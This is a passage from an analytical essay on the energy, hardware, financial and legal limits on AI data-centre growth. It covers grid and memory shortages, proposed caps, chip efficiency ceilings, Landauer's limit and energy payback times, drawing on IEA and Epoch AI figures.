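In 2026, companies are short of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, yet their data centre capacity keeps growing quickly. They have to get past these shortages long before AI could overheat the planet or use up its sunlight.

### Where construction stands

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres of all kinds will use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. This is slightly above the 950 TWh that the agency projected earlier in 2026. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, so the new projection implies average growth of about 15.6% a year from 2025. The 2030 figure equals a constant 114 GW, or about 0.6% of the energy the world uses now.

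According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW today and expects developers to add another 120 GW by 2030, with three quarters of the new capacity for AI. The agency also used satellite images to track 93 large sites built for AI. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, and should reach about 50 GW when construction is finished. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for the end of 2025, which is higher than the 17 GW at these sites, probably because Epoch counts AI chips in every kind of data centre.

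The largest AI data center in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It can supply its computers with about 1,037 MW, more than the 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average, and cooling adds roughly a fifth to that. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

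Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

Construction plans suggest that the power record may rise more slowly. At the recent pace it would reach about 3,600 MW by the spring of 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest site by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to have 2,263 MW. A record of 2,263 MW would mean that the record was doubling about every 16 months. However, Epoch AI lists sites only once construction has started, so a project started in 2027 could still take the record.

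### How long each shortage takes to relieve

The table gives waiting times from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

| What developers need | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| A gas turbine | about 5 years |
| A transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| A new chip factory | about 2 years |
| Enough memory for AI chips | shortage could last until at least late 2027 |

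Grid connections take longest because a large data centre may need new transmission lines, which take three to five times as long to build as a solar or wind farm. In *Thinking fast, building slow*, the insurer Allianz notes that developers can build a data centre in under two years but may wait up to seven for a connection in Northern Virginia, where data centres are already clustered. Allianz calculates that the United States would need about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year to meet expected demand, around ten times what it builds now.

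Manufacturers have long backlogs of orders for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that equipment can use it, and for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, describes the manufacturers as cautious about building more factories. They plan modest expansion at existing plants. Their caution is understandable, since a factory that opens in five years would be a poor investment if the AI boom had ended by then.

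The memory shortage developed much faster. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and by late 2025 stocks had fallen from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

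Chip production is also vulnerable to shortages of materials such as helium. Chip factories use helium for cooling and preventing contamination, and the IEA knows of no substitute for it in making high-performance chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had bought more than half their helium from the Gulf, kept operating by drawing on stocks and other contracts.

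These shortages affect growth in different ways. If every turbine takes five years to arrive, developers can order five years ahead, and capacity can then grow as fast as before, only later. A limit on how much factories produce each year slows percentage growth over time. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Starting from 30 GW, AI capacity could grow by 83% in the first year but only 45% in the second, because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger total.

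If memory makers never produced more than enough for 25 GW of AI servers a year, AI capacity would eventually stop growing. If servers last six years, that would happen at 150 GW, when the whole year's production would go into replacing old machines. AI would then be using less than 1% of the energy the world uses today, and people would be safe from AI dominance for as long as the limit held. But memory makers are already rushing to build more factories, which take about two years to open. In the long run, AI capacity can grow about as fast as companies can expand production of whatever is scarcest.

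Money may also run short. The IEA expects $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than technology companies can fund themselves. In 2026 their spending will absorb almost all the cash they generate, so they are borrowing more. Investors have become warier. Companies that specialise in renting out AI chips gained about $0.5 trillion in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of it by February 2026. If investors decide that AI will not repay them, growth could slow sharply even if power and chips are available.

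### Whether power sets the pace

Analysts disagree about how much the electricity shortage matters compared with the others. In December 2025, Epoch AI published an essay arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, concluded in July 2026 that the United States will probably be able to power its data centres, even though they might need 100 GW by 2030. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but demand had barely grown either, so the slow growth is weak evidence of how fast suppliers could expand.

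The main argument is that power costs little compared with chips. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers, which is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. Using a kilowatt continuously for five years costs about $4,400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity prices doubled, the total cost of building the data centre and powering it for those five years would rise by less than a tenth. Leaving finished equipment idle for lack of electricity would cost much more.

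Developers can also avoid the wait for a grid connection. Ostrovsky describes how Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. Data centres that stay on the grid could agree to cut their use when demand peaks. If they gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption this way, equal to a full shutdown for 22 hours, American grids would have room for another 76 GW. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

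Allianz takes the opposite view and calls the grid the critical bottleneck. It reports that half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity American developers had planned for 2026 has been delayed or cancelled. Early that year, the Department of Energy used emergency powers to make data centres switch to backup generators during peak demand. Requests to connect to American grids total 1.84 TW, more than all the country's power plants can produce, although some are speculative.

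On-site power has limits as well. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because its demand swings quickly and turbines sometimes break down. A 1 GW site would therefore need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, which are in short supply. Developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site power by early 2026, but had only 5.6 GW under construction. By August, plans for gas plants linked to American data centres had reached about 180 GW, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. With a five-year wait for turbines, few of the newer plans can produce power before 2030. In the spring, the IEA expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030.

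Much of this disagreement is about timing, since neither side claims that the world lacks energy for AI. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year. Data centres' use is set to grow by only about 100 TWh a year. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science for *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that reliable power is scarce where and when it is needed. Companies can solve that problem with enough money and time, so the evidence supports Epoch AI's view that power won't stop AI and Allianz's view of how much it slows construction now.

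More power alone would not make AI grow much faster. Memory production allows 25 GW of new AI capacity a year, and the IEA already expects developers to add 90 GW over about four years, or about 22.5 GW a year. If grid operators connected every waiting project tomorrow, many of the buildings would stand partly empty until memory makers caught up. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an announced data centre is only a claim on power, land and equipment. Estimates of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 range from 383 to 793 TWh, largely because nobody knows how many announced data centres will be built.

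### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI has estimated how much such delays could add up to. Its estimate starts from the lead time, the period between planning a project and putting the resulting AI model to use. A company that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but one that wants tens of millions may have to wait for someone to build a factory.

| What the company must do | Investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
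|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The estimate for a new chip factory is longer than the IEA's partly because it includes permits and other work before construction. Overall, Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold rise in computing adds about a year to the lead time.

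Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see results before they commit more money. When OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to commit money in stages instead, with perhaps ten times as much at each stage if the previous one paid off. Each stage takes longer than the last, and the delays add up.

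Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of computing when the model was published and was increasing it 2.2-fold each year. At that pace, the company would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would get there around 2035.

Even with a substantial delay of five years, going from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years means growing by about 52% a year. At that rate, computing would grow much faster than everything else for as long as companies could pay for it.

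The five years are also a projection from rough estimates. Epoch AI gives the added lead time as a year in one place and eight months in another, and accepts that it might be only four months. It adds that governments could pay for a crash programme, or robots could speed up construction. It had expected one of its examples, Meta's Hyperion data centre, in late 2029 or 2030, but its November 2026 ranking moves the date up to 2028. Epoch AI (2025) also found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less.

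### Limits made by law

Governments can make shortages last longer than markets alone would. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centres in Texas, with some exemptions. According to the IEA, planned data centres in several places, including Texas, would need far more power than the grid can currently support at its peak. A pause gives grid operators time to catch up, but it doesn't limit how much energy AI may eventually use, so it only delays AI dominance.

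Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cap on data centres, which could have a lasting effect if it stayed in force. Noah Smith's proposal, described earlier, would instead reserve enough energy and land for people. Suppose a law reserved for people the roughly 28,000 TWh of electricity that the world now uses outside data centres. People would keep that amount, but their share would shrink because AI could still grow without limit by building new power plants. If a law instead capped data centres at 5% of all electricity, people would keep 95% of the total, but the total might grow more slowly.

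A cap on data centres' share of electricity would not affect anyone at first. The IEA expects data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. If their use then grew by 15% a year and all other use by 3%, their share would reach 5% in about 2034 and 10% in about 2041. A 10% cap passed now would therefore cost the industry almost nothing for the next fourteen years. That might make the law easier to pass, but nobody would learn whether it could be enforced until AI companies were much richer and had strong reasons to get rid of it.

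Computing can also grow under a cap on electricity, as chips become more efficient. This matters for Smith's argument about jobs, which depends on a shortage of computing, but it matters much less for protecting people's access to energy and land.

### What would make a cap last

Data centres are easier to regulate than most things a government might want to limit. A gigawatt site costs $40 billion to $50 billion, needs as much power as a large city, and cannot be moved. Epoch AI finds such sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and can estimate their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Its *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI is a private organisation with no legal power to inspect buildings or demand records, so governments could do better.

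Five companies make nearly all AI chips, and a few factories produce the advanced memory and packaging. Much of the most advanced chip-making equipment comes from one Dutch company, ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. A government that controlled sales of this equipment could limit computing without finding every data centre. The memory shortage shows that holding yearly production constant would eventually stop AI's growth.

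Local opposition can also stop projects without any national law. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the United States, according to the IEA. Some of this opposition comes from fear of higher household bills, and residents could keep pressing politicians for as long as data centres affect them.

Companies could get around a badly written cap in several ways. If it applied only to sites above 100 MW, a developer could replace a gigawatt site with eleven smaller ones. Epoch AI has worked out how a company might train a single model on 10 GW spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so splitting up sites would not necessarily prevent large projects. A limit on grid connections would encourage companies to generate their own power, which would still use gas and land that people might need. A cap would therefore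 have to cover all the energy a company's data centres use, wherever it comes from. Lawyers could challenge even a well-written cap, and plaintiffs in the United States are already arguing that bans on new data centres are unconstitutional.

Relocation is harder to prevent. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 but has since invited applications for 200 MW. Developers have proposed more than 6 GW across Southeast Asia, with much of the momentum in neighbouring Malaysia, which offers incentives to AI companies. These figures show that a small country's restraint does little to limit the region, though not how many projects moved because of Singapore's pause.

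Many governments are competing for data centre investment. At least 37 American states offer tax incentives, India has introduced new ones, and the European Union wants to triple its capacity within five to seven years. China also supports the industry, although its president has warned against building too much and Chinese developers have cancelled many projects.

An agreement between China, the United States and the European Union would cover 80% of the world's data-centre capacity, or about 96 GW of 120 GW. If all three froze their capacity while the remaining 24 GW grew by 15% a year, the rest of the world would catch up with them after about ten years, and sooner if companies moved their planned projects there. The agreement would last longer if it also covered chip sales, because most other countries cannot make advanced chips. Even China struggles to replace the leading suppliers.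 A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own chips has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

In an interview published by Forethought, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that restraint would be unstable because competition would make it hard for anyone to choose slower growth. He also discusses why physical production matters for military power. Binder has studied a possible "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots do all the work of building more factories and robots. Using tables that record what each industry buys from the others, he estimates that such an economy could double in size roughly every year, even under heavy regulation.

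The strength of this argument depends on how fast an economy could grow without the cap. If a country that keeps to the cap grows by 2% a year and its rival grows by 5%, the rival's economy gains about a third on it in ten years. The first country might accept that uncomfortable gap for the sake of safety. If the rival's economy instead doubles every year, its relative size grows more than 800-fold over the same period, and the first country would soon be unable to defend itself. The person who shared the same interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

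If Binder is right, countries would find it easiest to agree on a cap before robots can build factories without people. Until that point, each country would give up less by waiting for the others to sign, and inspectors would have a limited number of data centres and chip factories to check, all of which take years to build.

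## How efficiency gains loosen the limits

Even under a cap on electricity, AI could do more each year, because engineers keep building chips that do more computation per joule and writing software that needs less computation for the same result. The two gains multiply, so if a chip becomes twice as efficient and the program needs half the computation, a task takes a quarter of the energy.

### Better chips and better software

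The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown 40% a year, doubling about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Chips use less energy per operation when they store numbers in fewer bits, but the results are less precise, so a fair comparison uses the same number of bits. With 16-bit numbers, the Nvidia H100 does up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip does up to 2.1 × 10^12.

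Epoch AI estimates that the chips use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. Eliminating every other use would multiply the computation per joule by 2.5, but operators could do that only once.

Researchers usually measure progress in software by how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed score. *But won't we run out of data* quotes a 2024 estimate that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, making software about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's 2025 paper *GATE*, which models how AI could change the economy, cites studies with halving times of 9 to 16 months. With a halving time of 16 months, software becomes about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

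One difficulty is that tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models often have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model of capability C gets the following score on a test of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and the parameter α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two models that were given different tests can then be compared through other models that were given both. This method's estimates of software progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

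Progress may have been less even than these rates suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, attributes much of the gain in core learning methods to the Transformer, the design developers adopted for language models in 2017 and 2018. It estimates that other changes to these methods have since brought perhaps another tenfold gain, or only 30% to 40% a year, though it counts some other kinds of progress separately. The Transformer's advantage over the previous design also grows with model size, so a gain measured on the largest models may not apply to small ones.

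The table combines the chip trend with a slow and a fast rate of software progress.

| Halving time for the computation needed | Software gain in five years | Chip gain in five years | Combined gain | Energy for a task that takes 1 kWh now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 13 times | 5.4 times | 72 times | 14 Wh |
| 8 months | 181 times | 5.4 times | 970 times | 1 Wh |

The software rates come from training. The energy needed to run a finished model may fall at a different rate, and recently it seems to have fallen faster. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, and Google claimed a 33-fold drop in one year, according to Ars Technica's *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* (2025). If chips improved by 40% a year, the remaining sevenfold gain in the IEA's figure must have come from software and how companies run it. A tenfold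 gain every year would compound to 100,000-fold over five years, but a few exceptional years are a poor basis for such a long projection.

### Whether the same work is getting cheaper

AI companies publish their prices but rarely their energy use, so most evidence on running costs comes from prices. Researchers usually pick a test score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

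Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. But they warn that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from using more expensive models. The best available performance can therefore become more expensive even as the price of any fixed level falls sharply.

A different method gives a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices, estimated each model's capability from its test scores, and calculated how prices changed for models of the same capability, using the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at the same capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of this came from new models that offered more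 capability at similar prices, since companies hardly changed the prices of models they were already selling. From January to July 2026 there was no measurable fall.

The result depends on which tests go into the capability scale. Six of the ten tests that link older and newer models show signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them on the scale, which changes the estimated price decline. Across the methods Zhu tried, the central estimate of that decline ranges from 29% to 59% a year.

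Some of the disagreement is about which prices count most. Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, an unweighted index fell sevenfold in a year, while one weighted by use fell 21-fold. These figures come from a single marketplace and a simpler calculation than the main index, but they suggest that the heaviest users of AI may have seen prices fall nearly as fast as Epoch AI reports, or faster.

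A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because many recent models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls by 40% but a task takes two thirds more tokens, the task costs the same. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but the data were too limited to rule one out. They included only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure.

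Rising bills may instead reflect longer tasks. An essay on Redwood Research's blog looks at the longest tasks that leading models complete half the time. The models do these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that percentage has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

Toby Ord thinks the cost of running models will be harder to reduce. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Ord argues that this helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time the model runs. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, but said there was little data and that reinforcement learning had probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

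None of these studies measures energy use. They track prices, which a company can cut by accepting a loss or keep steady while its costs fall. Still, every central estimate shows the price of a fixed ability falling, so an energy shortage would mainly hold back the newest and most demanding uses of AI. Work that AI can already do would keep getting cheaper, which would also lower the most that people can earn for doing it.

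### How efficient chips can become

The brain shows that computing hardware has room to become more efficient. It runs on 20 W, and Carlsmith's central estimate is that it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. If that is right, it does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 36 times as many as an H100.

Silicon chips may eventually do better than that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a ceiling for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips. In their model, a chip spends energy on switching its transistors and on charging the wires that connect them. The energy for one operation is

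E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The table explains the symbols and gives the values they considered possible for the best chip that anyone could build.

| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q, heat from switching one transistor | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | physical minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier; a realistic circuit with controls |
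| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | ten times better than today; no better than today |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | smallest plausible transistors; industry forecast for 2037 |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | lowest practical value; industry forecast |

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire holds per volt. For a given length of wire, it has hardly changed in 15 years, so most of the energy savings in wires would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter. But transistors leak more current and become less reliable if the voltage is too low.

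At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 J per operation, which allows roughly 10^16 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a lower average of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, partly because a high value for either transistors or wires is enough to make an operation use a lot of energy.

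That ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying longer numbers takes energy roughly in proportion to the square of their length, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. This is 207 times what the H100 achieves. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach this ceiling in about 16 years. The estimate of the ceiling is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, which moves the date by about five years. If efficiency instead doubled every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues report for computing since 2000, it would take about 21 years.

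| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power for 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700 W |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 20 W |
| Ceiling for present technology, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 W |
| Ceiling for present technology, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 0.2 W |

At the 16-bit ceiling, chips that matched the brains of all 5 billion people of working age would draw 17 GW. If chips still took 40% of a data centre's power, the total would be 43 GW. H100s working on 16-bit numbers would bring the total to about 8.75 TW. The earlier figure of 3.75 TW was lower because it used the chips' higher rating for less precise numbers. AI data centres could already draw 30 GW at the end of 2025, not far below 43 GW, so a cap that froze AI's power use at today's level might do little to protect jobs twenty years from now. If matching a brain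 takes 10^17 FLOP/s, however, data centres would need 4.3 TW even with chips at the ceiling, and such a cap would still greatly limit AI labour.

The ceiling may be too high for a complete computer, because the estimate covers mainly the short wires inside the part of the chip that does arithmetic. Computers also have to fetch numbers from memory, and in current hardware reading one bit takes about 5 × 10^-12 J, more than thirty times as much as a 16-bit operation. The ceiling could also be too low, because the estimate excludes technologies that might do better, including chips that compute inside their memory and chips that use light.

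If chips stop improving, electricity will set a minimum price for computation, however cheap the chips become. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at their rated efficiency uses about $2 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling and other overheads. At the 16-bit ceiling it would use about $10,000, so the minimum would matter only for far larger projects.

### Why erasing information takes energy

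A more basic limit applies to any computer that throws information away. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the cell which value it held. The laws of physics do not allow that difference to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. Rolf Landauer calculated the least possible amount in 1961:

E = k × T × ln 2.

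Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 J. An H100 uses enough energy in one 16-bit operation to erase about 250 million bits at this limit. A chip at the efficiency ceiling for 4-bit operations would use enough per operation to erase about 74,000.

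The formula gives a lower limit for colder computers, but cooling a computer on Earth would save no energy overall. Even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to move the heat from the cold chip to the warmer air outside. In space, a computer could radiate its heat away at a lower temperature, though it would need much larger radiators.

Reversible computing avoids the limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate produces enough extra output to recover its inputs. The extra bits would soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy its final answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them. Because no step erases anything, Landauer's formula sets no minimum energy use for the calculation itself.

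Saving energy in practice also requires different circuits. An ordinary chip charges a transistor quickly and then drains the charge, losing the energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage slowly and recovers most of the energy for the next step. Slower changes lose less energy. In a simple circuit, taking ten times as long for each step cuts the loss to about a tenth, but the owner needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

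That is a bad trade while chips cost far more than electricity, but it would make more sense if robots could build chips cheaply and energy were the main expense, as it might be in the long run. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their ceiling because engineers would have to redesign the hardware substantially. So their ceiling is the better guide to the next few decades, but a weak basis for predicting what AI could do over centuries.

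### How much computation Earth could support

*GATE* combines the chip ceiling with a limit on heat. Epoch AI caps computers' energy use at 1% of the energy Earth receives from the Sun, or about 5 × 10^22 J a year. This is roughly 1,600 TW, which is 80 times what the world uses now and a third more than the 1,200 TW used earlier as a threshold for dangerous waste heat. Generating this much energy from sources that add heat would warm the planet by nearly a degree before feedbacks. Multiplying the energy by the 4-bit chip ceiling gives a limit of about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year.

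A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The limit therefore allows

2 × 10^38 / (3.2 × 10^22) = 6 × 10^15 brain-equivalents,

or about 800,000 for each person alive. The model approaches this limit gradually. If companies installed enough hardware to reach it exactly, the model would let them use only half.

Epoch AI treats the limit as very uncertain, and the table shows why.

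| Assumptions | Limit in FLOP a year | Brain-equivalents per person |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use stays at today's level, chips much worse than the central ceiling | 8.6 × 10^34 | 340 |
| 1% of Earth's sunlight, central chip ceiling | 2 × 10^38 | 800,000 |
| All of Earth's sunlight, chips much better than the central ceiling | 5 × 10^41 | 2 billion |

Even in the lowest case, AI could do far more work than people can. That case gives computers all the energy the world uses today, leaving none for people, but if AI took only a tenth of that energy, there would still be 34 brain-equivalents per person. If AI needs 16-bit numbers and matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the central figure falls from 800,000 brain-equivalents per person to about 500, and the lowest case falls to about one for every five people.

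Better software could raise what AI does within any of these limits, although nobody knows how far. *GATE* sets the maximum software gain at 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another, and lets users choose anything from 50 to 100 million. Epoch AI calls the number "highly speculative" and bases it on three rough arguments:

- In theory, a program could learn to recognise the images in a standard test with about 10^11 FLOP of training. A leading system used 4 × 10^21, or 40 billion times as much.
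- A human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. One forecast puts the training needed for human-level AI at 10^36 with current methods, a trillion times as much.
- Software has improved roughly 10,000-fold since 2014, and another gain of the same size seems more likely than not.

Today's leading models take about 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times what a human brain does in 30 years. A brain uses about 5,000 kWh in that time, while a training run of this size on H100s uses at least 20 million kWh. Evolution shaped the brain long before birth, so a machine that starts from nothing may need more energy than a brain does. But the energy gap is so large that electricity is unlikely to be the final limit on how capable a model can become.

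### Whether efficiency saves energy

AI could use less energy as it becomes more efficient, but lower costs also encourage people to use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Let η be the amount of AI work done per joule, and suppose energy is the only cost. If energy costs p per joule, a unit of work costs p/η. Demand responds to this cost with elasticity ε, so a 1% fall in cost raises the amount of work people buy by about ε%. The amount of work is then proportional to (η/p)^ε. Dividing it by η gives the energy used, which at a constant energy price is proportional to

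η^(ε − 1).

If ε is 0.5, doubling efficiency cuts energy use by about 30%. If ε is 1, energy use stays the same, and if ε is 2, it doubles.

Energy is currently a small part of the cost of computing, so using less energy per computation lowers the price of AI by a much smaller percentage. If energy's share of the total cost is s and the price elasticity of demand for AI is ε, total energy use rises only if s × ε is greater than 1. At the rental prices given earlier, electricity is about 5.5% of the cost of an H100-hour. If only the electricity bill fell, ε would have to exceed 18 for total energy use to rise, and an elasticity that high is hard to believe.

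But efficiency gains in AI usually reduce the other costs as well. Software that needs half the computation also needs half the chips, so the whole cost falls by half and energy use rises if ε exceeds 1. New chips do more work per dollar as well as per joule. Epoch AI estimates that the performance companies get per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, slightly faster than the 40% annual gain in energy efficiency. At those rates, better chips would raise energy use if ε exceeded about 0.85.

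Electricity use in 2025 is consistent with a strong rebound. According to the IEA, energy per task fell at least tenfold a year, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. If the tenfold drop applied to everything these centres did, they did at least 15 times as much work as the year before, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.2 in the simple formula.

However, that number does not show that lower costs caused the growth, because the formula gives an ε above 1 whenever efficiency and energy use rise together, whatever the reason. The IEA also reports that revenue at major AI companies rose fivefold. If prices had fallen tenfold and customers had bought 15 times as much, revenue would have grown by only 50%. Customers therefore seem to have paid for new kinds of work, as well as buying more of the old kind because it was cheaper.

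New uses can easily outweigh savings on old ones. According to the IEA, if a simple AI query replaced every internet search, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Making videos, reasoning at length or carrying out long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If each search instead became a task that used a thousand times as much energy as a simple query, the total could approach 4,000 TWh a year, about eight times what all data centres used in 2025.

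Training follows a similar pattern. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year even though chips have become more efficient. Ostrovsky explains that developers have used the savings to build much larger models. Those models then attract more customers. Chip shortages strengthen this effect because companies have little reason to leave any chips idle, so they mostly use better software to do more work with the same machines and electricity.

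People might eventually have all the AI work they want, and efficiency gains would then reduce energy use quickly. At the slower rate of improvement in the first table, the work that took 30 GW at the end of 2025 would take about 0.4 GW five years later. AI could then produce most of the world's output while using a small share of the world's energy.

AI is less likely to need little energy if it also runs factories. Better chips and software reduce the energy needed to decide what to build, but not the energy needed to melt steel, make cement or move materials. Cheaper AI labour could lead companies to do much more of all three. An industrial economy run by AI might therefore need enormous amounts of energy even if its computers needed very little, and its growth rate would depend on the time and resources needed to build new sources of power.

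## What solar, nuclear and fusion power physically cost

The price of a new power plant in 2026 includes wages, interest, permits, profit and often a premium for scarce equipment. If machines did all the work, there would be no wages to pay, and robots working around the clock could relieve many of the shortages. But a plant would still need energy and materials to make, land to stand on and time to build. Over the long run, these physical requirements are a better guide than today's prices to how fast AI could expand its power supply.

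### How payback time limits growth

A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Let P be the total power supply and T the payback time. Adding one watt of supply takes T watt-days of energy if T is in days. If every joule goes into building more supply, then

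dP/dt = P / T.

The supply therefore grows at a rate of 1/T and doubles in 0.69 × T. A ten-day payback time allows it to double in about seven days, and a one-year payback time in about eight months. No supply can grow faster than this on its own output, even if labour, materials and land are free.

Actual growth would be slower, because some of the energy has to run computers, homes and everything else. If a share s of the energy goes into building new supply, the growth rate is s/T. With an energy payback time of one year and a tenth of the energy reinvested, the supply takes almost seven years to double.

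### What present methods allow

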